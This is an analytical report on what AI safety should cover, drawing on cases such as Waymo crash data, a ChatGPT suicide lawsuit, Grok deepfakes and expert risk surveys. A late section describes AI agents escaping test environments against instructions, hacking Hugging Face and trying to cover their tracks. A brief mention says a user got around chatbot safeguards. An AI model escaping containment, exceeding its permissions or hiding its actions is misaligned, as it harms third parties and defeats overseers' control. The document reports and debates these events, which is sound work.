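On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that they chose restriction in 40. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement to review certain developments.

According to Bonatesta's breakdown, voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centres and defeated 13 that would have supported them. The approved measures included five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. This breakdown is more accurate than the CNBC report quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), which said that all 41 measures would have restricted construction.

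Voters' reasons were mostly practical, and had more to do with their neighbourhoods and the grid than with the planet. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists energy bills, land use and local control. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, also describes anger about pollution and notes that Black environmental organisers had been campaigning on these issues for years.

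The results show that many people who live near proposed data centres want a say in whether the centres are built, and making the centres more efficient wouldn't give them one. The results don't represent American opinion as a whole, since such measures tend to reach the ballot where a project has already caused a dispute.

Grove City, Ohio, now requires voters' approval for any development that would use more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Most large AI data centres would exceed the electricity threshold several times over. Residents can still approve a project of any size, so the thresholds aren't caps, but the measure also sets enforceable standards for a development's impact on the community. A complete ban protects a town more firmly, though the developer may then build the same data centre, with the same generators, in a place that has held no vote.

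## Which harms in deployment and use are safety failures?

The harm a model causes in use depends heavily on who relies on it, what they use it for, and whether anyone catches its mistakes. By contrast, a data centre's generators pollute the same air whether its computers are marking homework or reading X-rays. The causes of harm in use are also harder to separate, because a developer, a deployer and a user may all have contributed to one injury.

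### The same model in two settings

In November 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University gathered more than 45 AI specialists in San Francisco for the Columbia Convening. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports the group's view that "safety assurance of AI is not possible without considering an intended use case". Someone has to decide how much harm is acceptable, and the answer would be very different for a school than for a hospital.

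One example is speech-to-text software that hospitals use to write up consultations. Researchers found that such tools had added racial comments, violent language and imaginary treatments to patients' records. Suppose a tool invents a sentence in one recording out of a hundred. If a podcaster uses it for subtitles, the errors will occasionally embarrass a guest. If a hospital uses it for 1,000 consultations a day, it will add about ten false sentences to patients' records daily, and another doctor may later prescribe a drug because of one. The hospital could reduce the danger without changing the model by keeping the recordings and having doctors check the transcripts.

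François and colleagues call this kind of failure an inappropriate deployment. People use the system for something it can't do reliably, though they don't abuse it, and both the builder and the user bear some responsibility. The person harmed may be someone else, such as a patient who didn't choose the transcription software or an asylum seeker who didn't choose the translation program that garbled their application. Similarly, a large car that protects its buyer can endanger other people on the road.

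The claim has limits. François and colleagues accept that a system built to do harm is, like a weapon, likely to be dangerous in any context. "Intended use" is also too narrow a test for general-purpose AI, because people use chatbots for many things their makers didn't intend but could easily have foreseen. Safety engineers normally consider foreseeable misuse too.

### Psychological injury from chatbots

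In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide sued OpenAI. They said their son had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and had come to confide in it. They alleged that over several months it had discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI denied responsibility. It said that the chatbot had told him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had got around its safeguards and that his suicidal thoughts had begun years earlier.

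Chat logs can show what the model wrote. OpenAI both developed and deployed the model, and it chose how the product should respond to signs of a crisis and whether the product should end a conversation. The company acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges. The cause of the death is much harder to establish, because we can't know what the boy would have done without the chatbot.

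OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With more than 800 million weekly users, that came to about 1.2 million people. The figure measures distress among users, not harm caused by the chatbot. Many of these people would have been suicidal without ChatGPT, and it may have helped some of them. OpenAI could learn more by giving a new safeguard to randomly chosen users first and comparing their outcomes with those of other users, but it would need information about users' health outside the chat.

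If severe psychological injury is a safety matter, as the York researchers argue, then a chatbot that contributes to a suicide has failed on safety even if it works well for almost everyone else. How often this happens is uncertain.

### Deepfakes and false debts

In December 2025 the social network X gave its users an easy way to edit other people's pictures with Grok, an AI model made by X's owner, xAI. Users asked it to undress women in photographs or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 images and estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate isn't a count of victims, because it includes images of people in swimwear and doesn't separate altered photographs from images of invented people.

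Users asked for the images and the model made them, so the immediate cause is clear and the dispute is about responsibility. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the consequences. But xAI had chosen to put the tool next to strangers' photographs and to publish the images it produced. The company restricted both functions in January 2026.

Separating safety from security works badly here. Engineers who do so would call this a security problem because the users acted deliberately, but the women in the photographs never used Grok, their distress was foreseeable, and the deployer could prevent much of it by changing a feature. The European Union has since banned apps for making such images. Testing for the worst abuse is difficult. François and colleagues point out that possessing child sexual abuse material is illegal in many countries, so a tester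 who gets a model to produce some may be committing a crime.

Wrongful decisions by public bodies can be easier to count once a court has forced the government to disclose its files. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which Coldicutt and colleagues mention among failures in welfare and justice, is older than the other cases but unusually well documented. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used it to tell people they had been overpaid benefits and had to repay the money. The scheme spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year's 26 fortnights.

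Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, or A$2,000 a fortnight, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the second half. The program assumed the person had earned A$1,000 every fortnight of the year, so they appeared to have hidden earnings while claiming benefits.

The software did its arithmetic correctly, but the government chose to treat an average as evidence of debt and to make recipients prove it wrong, often with payslips from years before. A judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. It remains uncertain how much illness the letters caused. Two mothers told a royal commission that their sons had killed themselves after learning of their debts.

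Robodebt used simple rules rather than machine learning, but a government could make the same mistake with a more advanced system. If safety means preventing injury, the foreseeable distress Robodebt caused was a safety failure, while its unlawful demand for money was a wrong that welfare law already covered. Few hiring or policing systems have had the kind of scrutiny Robodebt received. People rejected by an employer or stopped by the police may never learn that software played a part.

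### Driverless cars

Physical injuries are easier to see, but a count of them means little unless we know how much people used the machine. Coldicutt and colleagues describe a US investigation of 2.88 million Tesla vehicles, which followed 58 reports of traffic violations. Tesla's software needs a driver who is ready to take over, so a violation might be the fault of the software, an inattentive driver or a company that encouraged inattention by calling the product "Full Self-Driving", a name that a California judge found false in December 2025. We also can't tell from the 58 reports whether the cars are more dangerous than others, because the figure doesn't account for the distance driven.

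Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, publishes that distance. Its cars, which have no driver, had covered 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares their crashes with the number it would expect from human drivers in the same areas. The totals in the table are approximate, worked out from Waymo's percentages and differences.

| Crashes in 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
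|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

The counts include injuries to pedestrians and people in other cars, whoever was at fault. Injury crashes involving pedestrians fell by 93%, so much of the benefit goes to people who did not choose to use the service. Rear-end collisions that injured someone fell by only 48% and account for about half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes.

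A company's comparison of its own product with human drivers needs checking. Waymo raises the human figure for injury crashes to allow for the estimated 32% that are never reported to police. This is reasonable, but the true share may vary by city. Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes that deploy airbags or cause serious injuries, and its rates for these are still much lower than those of human drivers.

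The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, did its own study. It read each crash report from 2021 to 2024 and kept the crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. Waymo's own figure for injury crashes is almost the same. Results varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

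Robotaxis often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted in its account of the IIHS study. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. Waymo also says it hasn't driven enough to measure its effect on deaths alone. Still, two studies with different methods both found that its cars injure far fewer people per mile on city streets than human drivers do.

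IIHS couldn't calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors because federal rules don't require companies to report their mileage. It also considers the reporting system too weak to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

### The freeway ban

On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three cars had driven into a construction closure near Burlingame, and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere. It had already paused them once that year, after similar incidents in May, and gradually resumed them from late July. The company said the recent incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

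On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls covering all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand.

*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the federal recall notice, which lists at least eight cases of Waymo cars entering closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the problem, but three more cars entered closed lanes a few days later. Sataua dates the Burlingame incident to 5 November, so it isn't clear whether that incident involved the same three cars.

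The ban is consistent with the crash figures. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because the company has driven too little on freeways to make one there, so the 82% reduction does not measure the risk at a closed lane at freeway speed. California judged the same fleet acceptable on one kind of road and unacceptable on another, which illustrates the Columbia Convening's point. The state also acted on a hazard before anyone was injured, as a safety engineer would.

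The ban could still cause some injuries, since a passenger who can't take a robotaxi on the freeway may ride with a human driver instead. Without freeway figures for Waymo, nobody can say which is safer.

### Counting the harm avoided

Waymo's headline result, 841 fewer injury crashes, comes from a simple calculation. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, while the human rate was 3.77:

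crashes avoided = (3.77 − 0.67) × 271.3 = 841

The calculation assumes that a human would otherwise have driven every one of those miles. If a passenger would have taken the train or stayed at home, the robotaxi added a small risk and avoided none. Waymo argues that its service could increase the total number of crashes only by raising overall driving by more than 80%, but no single percentage can settle this, because the effect depends on how many of its miles replace human driving. Its cars could travel more than five miles for each human-driven mile they replace before causing more injury crashes, but if they replace none, every mile they travel adds risk.

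If we defined safety only by the harm AI does, we would count Waymo's 183 injury crashes but not the 841 it avoided, and the safest robotaxi would be one that never drove. We would also count a user whom ChatGPT left worse off, but not one whom it persuaded to call a helpline.

The wide definition concerns harm *from* AI, so it doesn't obviously include crashes that human drivers cause. Those crashes still matter because whether a risk is acceptable depends partly on the alternative. A hospital might reasonably accept a transcription tool that makes errors if its tired doctors make more errors by hand.

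A company can't justify every injury by pointing to a benefit. Waymo's cars mostly protect people on city streets, but a car that drives into a construction zone endangers the road crew, who gain little from a good record elsewhere. If Waymo can keep its cars out of closed lanes at a reasonable cost, it should, no matter how many crashes they have prevented.

Even the average human driver may be too low a standard. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told Sataua that robotaxis would have to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand. He also warned that the software changes constantly, so data from past driving may reveal little about the safety of today's cars. Waymo says its crash figures don't establish that its cars are safe enough. To establish that, it relies on a safety case, which it completes before releasing new software.

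### Should AI safety include the future of work?

Waymo's cars avoid crashes by removing the human driver, and if they replace taxis, some taxi drivers will lose their income. The position paper *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) argues that this kind of disruption may be the greatest immediate risk from AI. It criticises safety researchers for concentrating on harmful content, manipulation and existential risk while leaving out people's livelihoods.

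They describe six risks:

- Companies release systems before testing them properly and leave society to pay for the consequences later, including insecure jobs.
- Automation moves faster than workers can adapt, and favours those with the most skills.
- A few AI companies and their investors take most of the gains.
- Poorer countries come to depend on technology that others control.
- Students and researchers who rely on AI learn less and produce work that is more alike.
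- Developers train models on artists' and writers' work without fair payment, then compete with them.

The argument about income relies on what economists call consumption smoothing. People borrow when they are young, save in their best-paid years and spend the savings in retirement, so their standard of living stays fairly steady. This only works if they can roughly predict what they will earn. AI could therefore make people worse off before it replaces anyone, because someone who expects it to take over their occupation, but doesn't know when, has to save more and spend less now, even if the job never disappears.

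The argument about agency is closer to traditional AI safety. Governments and companies need people to work, pay taxes and buy things, which gives ordinary people some influence over them. Hazra and colleagues cite research suggesting that this influence would weaken if AI replaced most human labour. In the extreme case, humanity could lose control of its institutions even if no AI system rebelled. People who use the narrow definition of AI safety would also worry about that outcome, but it would take far more than the loss of some jobs.

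Hazra and colleagues reject slowing AI down, because development might move to other countries. They want governments to expand unemployment insurance and retraining, require watermarks on AI-generated content and make companies disclose their training data. They also recommend open models, better detection of AI-written text and a larger role for workers and unions in making policy.

One proposal is to pay creators royalties according to how much their work contributes to a model. It uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each participant adds across every order in which they could join. Suppose a model would earn £60 if trained on one novelist's books, £40 if trained on another's, and £80 if trained on both. The first novelist's books add £60 if the developer uses them first and £40 if it uses them second, an average of £50. The second novelist's books add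 £40 or £20, an average of £30. The two payments add up to the full £80. With millions of authors, nobody could train a model on every combination, so a real scheme would have to rely on estimates.

### What has happened to jobs?

The paper's evidence is now old. It cites a study which found that weekly advertisements for writing and coding work fell 21% relative to manual work after ChatGPT's release. Advertisements for image creation fell 17% after image generators appeared. These figures cover online freelance work, which clients can stop buying at once, so they don't show what happened to permanent employees. The paper also relies on a study of scientists by Aidan Toner-Rodgers that MIT disowned in May 2025, saying it had no confidence in the data.

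Later studies have found different effects on work. Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford used American payroll records and found in 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations had not fallen similarly. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of chatbot use to official records and found almost no effect on earnings or hours. Both findings could be right if employers first responded to AI by hiring fewer beginners and changed little for their existing staff. Neither study covers the much more capable AI agents of 2026.

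Luna Carmeno and colleagues found that 48% of studies on employment presented AI's effects as mainly negative, while 55% of those on income presented them as mainly positive. But more than half of all the well-being studies they reviewed were conceptual, so these percentages partly reflect what researchers expect.

Hazra and colleagues acknowledge the traditional economic reply that markets adapt, as when industrialisation ruined many artisans but led to new industries and occupations. They don't really rebut it, though they say elsewhere that generative AI differs from earlier technology because it can automate complex thinking in many industries at once. That is a good reason to doubt that markets will adapt this time, but it doesn't show that they won't. Even if they do, a 55-year-old translator may not benefit from jobs that appear ten years later.

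### Is losing a job a safety harm?

Unemployment can make people ill. Coldicutt and colleagues describe studies from China and the United States that link the spread of workplace robots to anxiety and depression and, in the United States, to more deaths from alcohol and drugs. In China, much of the distress was among men worried about their future income and employment. These findings are correlations, and places that adopt robots may differ in other ways. The robots also protect workers from heavy lifting and dangerous conditions.

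There is some evidence from Germany that retraining and new job opportunities reduced the effect on some workers' mental health. Unemployment therefore looks like other harms in use, in that the same machine does more damage in some settings than in others, but the setting here is a country's labour market. A robot manufacturer can't provide unemployment insurance by redesigning its product, and a safety assessor has no good way to judge whether a retraining programme will work.

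Treating every lawful job loss as a safety failure would also mean raising a safety objection when a bank replaced clerks with AI but not when it replaced them with an ordinary database, though the clerks' situation would be the same. A safety assessor reviewing self-driving taxis would have to weigh drivers' wages against pedestrians' injuries, and it isn't clear why a specialist in accidents should make that choice. Voters and governments already make such decisions through taxes, benefits and employment law.

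Lawful displacement of workers is therefore better understood as an economic change that calls for economic policy. It is still serious, and most of Hazra and colleagues' recommendations would be just as useful without the word "safety". They rely on Kasirzadeh's idea of accumulative risk to answer people who want AI safety to cover only catastrophes. That idea is a good reason to study mass unemployment, but not to give every redundancy a safety assessment.

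Some of AI's effects on work are safety failures. Hazra and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI tools which monitor staff and manage their workloads can damage workers' well-being. If such software sets a pace that injures warehouse workers' backs, or watches call-centre staff so closely that some become ill, the harm comes directly from how the system runs. The employer can slow the pace, and the developer can build a limit into the software.

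Replacing staff with software can also put other people in danger. Suppose a hospital dismisses half its night nurses because software now monitors the patients. The nurses' lost wages are a matter for employment law and social insurance. But if the software fails to detect that a patient has stopped breathing, and no nurse is close enough to notice, that is a safety failure. The hospital should have considered that risk before cutting the jobs.

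## How would priorities change?

Under a wide definition, moderators' trauma, polluted neighbourhoods and faulty hospital software would compete with human extinction for money and attention. Many critics think extinction has been getting more than its fair share of both. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Britain's House of Lords also thought that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

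### Does extinction crowd out other concerns?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this "distraction hypothesis" on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, of whom 1,500 were British and the rest American. Three groups read five news headlines with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A fourth read none. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

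Reading about extinction made people somewhat more willing to believe that AI could cause it, raising their ratings by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. But it didn't consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Participants in the third experiment thought these harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

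One result did suggest that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of these harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. In the larger third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and could easily have been due to chance.

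The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't stop people caring about bias or jobs, but they can't show what years of such headlines would do. Participants rated each kind of harm on its own scale, so they could raise one rating without lowering another. A foundation with $10 million to give away has to spend less on one harm if it spends more on another, and a parliament with time for only one AI bill faces a similar trade-off. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* uses the result to support a general presumption that claims of distraction are false, but a survey of attitudes can't justify that presumption.

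Concern about present harms might even help people who worry about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to keep the public engaged, and that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health.

There is much less evidence about funding. To find out whether work on extinction draws money away from other work, researchers would have to track the same funders for years and check whether their grants for research on bias fell as their grants for research on extinction rose. Growth in extinction grants alone wouldn't show this, because some of that money might never have gone to AI ethics.

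The evidence on staff and policy is mostly indirect, and it is mixed. The Bletchley summit is the clearest case of crowding out, because frontier risks filled its agenda. Britain's AI Safety Institute was also small, so testing a model's knowledge of viruses left staff less time to test it for bias. But when the institute gave up its work on bias, ministers cited crime and national security rather than extinction. At the American institute, individual rights and loss of control both lost priority because the government wanted less regulation.

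### What 272 experts put first

If all AI risks go on one list, someone has to rank them. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, read each other's anonymous answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. 214 experts completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

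Each expert rated only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that AI might cause in the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. They did this twice, first assuming business as usual and then assuming that governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions.

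Assuming business as usual, the experts rated five risks as the most severe on average: dangerous capabilities (such as deception or skill at designing weapons), competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Their order means little, because only 0.05 points on a five-point scale separated the first from the fifth. The experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, and gave 18 of the 24 risks a chance of at least 10%. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) notes that the risks overlap, so these figures should not be added together.

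Environmental and labour harms moved up the list once the experts assumed that people took precautions.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, with precautions | Experts with relevant knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 12% | 120 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 12% | 84 |
| Environmental harm | 12% | 34 |
| Inequality and unemployment | 11% | 66 |
| Concentration of power | 11% | 80 |
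| AI pursuing its own goals | 9% | 125 |
| Competition between developers | 7% | 68 |

The experts thought precautions would cut the risk from dangerous capabilities by about 10 percentage points. They expected the risk of environmental harm to fall by only 5 points, from the 17% that PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* gives for business as usual. With precautions, environmental harm therefore ranked above AI that pursues its own goals, the risk that most worried the founders of AI safety.

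This helps answer the objection that a wide definition would fill AI safety with trivial harms, but the figures need careful interpretation. Only 34 people rated environmental harm, the fewest for any risk, and specialists may be especially worried about their own subject. Data centres use so little of the world's electricity that a 12% chance of AI devastating a continent's environment by 2030 is hard to believe. Some experts may have been thinking of the $100 billion threshold instead. One pointed out that if a million software engineers on $100,000 each lost a year's work, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society as a whole was flourishing. A catastrophe in the unemployment row may therefore be very different from one in the weapons row.

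The study doesn't show where harm to data workers would rank, because it had no separate category for that harm. The nearest category combined lost jobs, worse jobs and exploitative employers. Saeri and colleagues also defined "affected stakeholders" as those indirectly affected by AI's decisions or outputs, which doesn't obviously include moderators or miners. Only two of the 211 experts who gave their region were from Africa.

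Most of the experts expected substantial harm. They disagreed most sharply about the probability of catastrophe, especially from misaligned AI, dangerous capabilities and concentration of power, which have few precedents. When each expert chose their three greatest concerns, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of lists.

Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. The experts answered before the escapes by AI agents that alarmed so many people in 2026.

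### A simple priority rule

ISO 31000, an international standard for managing risk, advises organisations to rank risks by likelihood and impact, and then to divide their effort in proportion to the expected harm. This leaves out whether the effort would work. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask their experts about that either, and they acknowledge that a moderate risk that is easy to fix may deserve money before a catastrophic one that nobody can reduce. A better rule for a funder is:

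priority = (probability × severity × share that the money can prevent) ÷ cost

Suppose a grantmaker has $100 million and two proposals, and measures severity in years of healthy life lost. The numbers here are invented. The first proposal addresses badly designed software that is certain to injure a million people over the next decade, each of whom will lose a tenth of a year of healthy life. The total loss is 100,000 years, and the money would prevent 20% of it.

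The second concerns a 1 in 10,000 chance that AI will kill all 8 billion people alive, who would otherwise have had 40 more healthy years each. That makes 320 billion years, and the money would remove one two-thousandth of the risk. With the cost in millions of dollars, the scores are:

injuries: 1 × 100,000 × 0.2 ÷ 100 = 200

extinction: 0.0001 × 320 billion × 0.0005 ÷ 100 = 160

The grantmaker should therefore fund the work on injuries, because it saves 200 healthy years per $1 million. The table shows how easily this answer changes.

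| Assumption | Injuries | Extinction | Higher priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 200 | 160 | Injuries |
| The chance of extinction is 1 in 1,000 | 200 | 1,600 | Extinction |
| Future people count, and would have lived ten times as many healthy years as those now alive have left | 200 | 1,760 | Extinction |
| The money prevents only 10% of the injuries | 100 | 160 | Extinction |
| The chance of extinction is 1 in 1,000, but the money removes only 1/100,000 of the risk | 200 | 32 | Injuries |

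Estimates of the probability differ by much more than the tenfold change in the table. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments that put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, but those tournaments defined catastrophe much more strictly than Saeri and colleagues do, for example as 800 million deaths. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, thinks there is a greater than 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade. At 10%, the extinction proposal would score 160,000, while preventing all the injuries would score 1,000.

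The value of future people is a moral question that no survey of AI experts can settle. Some philosophers think the greatest loss in extinction would be the lives that never happened, which could be far more than ten times the number in the table. Others think never being born harms nobody, so they would leave the severity at 320 billion years.

The share of harm that money can prevent gets the least attention and may be the hardest figure to estimate. A hospital can count its software's errors before and after a change, but funders of research on controlling advanced AI have no similar count for extinction. They have to judge the research by signs of progress, such as whether a method works on today's models. Some of that research might also increase the danger by making AI more capable. Someone could therefore agree with Hubinger about the probability and still doubt that a particular project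 deserves money.

The definition of AI safety determines which proposals a grantmaker compares, but the choice between them depends on the figures assumed. Under the narrow definition, the grantmaker would never see the proposal on injuries, even in the two cases where it does more good. Under the wide definition, the grantmaker would consider both proposals and might still spend everything on preventing extinction. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want proposals to be judged on their merits, but people who agree with that can still put very different numbers into the formula.

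The rule also applies only to money that someone is free to spend on anything. An employer whose machine crushes a worker's hand can't refuse to pay for treatment because malaria nets would save more lives. Similarly, a developer that exposes moderators to violent videos owes them care, even if a grant for biosecurity would prevent more harm. Much of the spending on data workers and local pollution would come from the companies responsible, so it needn't reduce grants for research on catastrophes.

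### The dispute of September 2026

In late summer 2026, news broke that a large group of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment. Phillips (2026) recounts in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* how the agents reached the open internet against explicit instructions, worked together to hack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to cover their tracks. Anthropic and Meta then admitted that some of their models had also escaped during tests.

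On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Coxon wrote that "no other human activity poses this level of danger". Hubinger supported Coxon and gave the 10% estimate. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work that led to modern AI, called that figure "not unreasonable". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed permanently banning superintelligent AI and pausing advanced research until the United States had strict safety rules.

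The escapes strongly supported the view of people who already put catastrophe first. They showed that existing systems can act against instructions and break out of containment, so loss of control is no longer only a thought experiment. They didn't show that such systems could kill everyone, and Hubinger's 10% remains a personal judgement. They also don't favour the narrow definition over the wide one, because the wide one also covers an agent that breaks into another company's systems.

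Others called the alarm a distraction. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, warned that people who blindly believed predictions of extinction would miss real risks, such as economic or social upheaval. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, objected more to who had set the terms of the debate than to the probability. In Ball's view, the industry has cultivated a myth of geniuses whose creations are too powerful for anyone else to understand, and journalists rarely ask where predictions of extinction come from. Ball's criticism is a good reason to examine the predictions closely, but a warning that benefits a company can still be true. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers.

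In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) thought that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value it, and that people could use other AI systems to fight back. The first claim is weak, since intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness. Franzen was more worried about people using AI to oppress and kill each other. Much of this harm already falls under the narrow definition, which includes catastrophic misuse, so someone can dismiss the risk of AI turning on humanity and still want AI safety to concentrate on disasters.

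The left was divided. Phillips describes activists who see talk of extinction as "criti-hype", criticism that helps technology companies by exaggerating the power of their products. They would rather discuss data centres, surveillance and the treatment of workers in poorer countries. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, the best-known advocates of this view, regard chatbots as elaborate autocomplete. But a program that breaks into a company's systems does much the same harm whether or not it understands what it writes.

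Phillips rejects the idea that we must choose between the two concerns. Earlier panics, such as the one over the Y2K computer bug, make people doubt the next warning, but a later warning can still be right, as in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. Many of those now calling for precautions are academics or regulators with no AI product to sell, such as the governor of the Bank of England, who has warned about the risk to banks' systems. Phillips adds that people can accept that advanced AI could be far more dangerous than the critics allow without finding extinction especially plausible.

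The public doesn't seem to have chosen either. Franzen cites a poll dated 9 September in which 64% of Americans thought advanced AI was likely to threaten humanity's survival eventually, and 80% expected extensive job losses within ten years. Critics have accused the polling firm, Blue Rose Research, of asking leading questions, so the figures may be too high. November's local votes against data centres also suggest that the alarm didn't make people lose interest in local problems, though many of the measures were probably under way before September.

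### Measures that serve both agendas

Some precautions are worth taking whichever danger someone fears most. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan say the most neglected defence against AI's risks is societal resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume this must lead to superintelligence.

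A hospital can make itself more resilient by keeping offline copies of its records and training staff to work without its computers. This would help after a faulty software update, a criminal attack or a break-in by escaped AI agents, and the hospital doesn't have to know which is most likely. Kasirzadeh's theory of accumulating harm depends on the repair of institutions, which resilience would also speed up. Resilience would do less against an AI system that could defeat every defence, and it can leave hospitals paying for protection against dangers that developers created.

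A requirement to report serious incidents could also serve both agendas, since it could cover both an agent that escapes from a test and a chatbot that encourages someone to attempt suicide. The public often has to rely on leaks, lawsuits or companies' own announcements to learn about such incidents. Legal protection for whistleblowers could help both a researcher at Anthropic who thinks a model is dangerous and a data worker in Nairobi who objects to labelling footage from someone's bathroom.

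Slowing the race between developers might help even more. Peter Slattery, a researcher on the Delphi study, calls competition "an instrumental risk that creates other risks" in Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*. A company in a hurry may skip a test for dangerous capabilities and give its labelling contractor an impossible deadline. In the study, precautions reduced the chance of a catastrophe from competition by 10 percentage points, one of the largest falls for any risk.

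The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* suggests regulation, liability, compulsory insurance and transparency requirements. If these applied to every developer, a careful company would lose less business to a careless one. For problems that come from the structure of the economy, such as concentrated power, the paper also suggests competition policy and labour protections. International agreements may also be necessary, because a developer in another country could otherwise ignore the rules.

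A grantmaker who had paid for all of these shared measures would still need to choose among the remaining harms, judging how likely each was, how much it mattered and whether the money would make any difference. Counselling for moderators, for example, won't stop an AI system from evading its operators. Screening orders for synthetic DNA could make it harder to build a biological weapon, but it won't reduce workers' hours.

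## Who would have to do what?

Unlike a grantmaker, a company can't leave a harm for someone else to deal with if the law makes it responsible. To turn a definition of AI safety into a duty, lawmakers have to decide which harms count, who has to act on them, what they must do and what happens if they don't. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine sets of rules for the most advanced models, from state bills to the European Union's code of practice. Under all nine, developers write a safety framework, assess a model's risks, take steps to reduce them and publish the framework, sometimes with parts removed. The rules differ much more on which harms the framework has to cover.

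### More than 50 people or $1 billion

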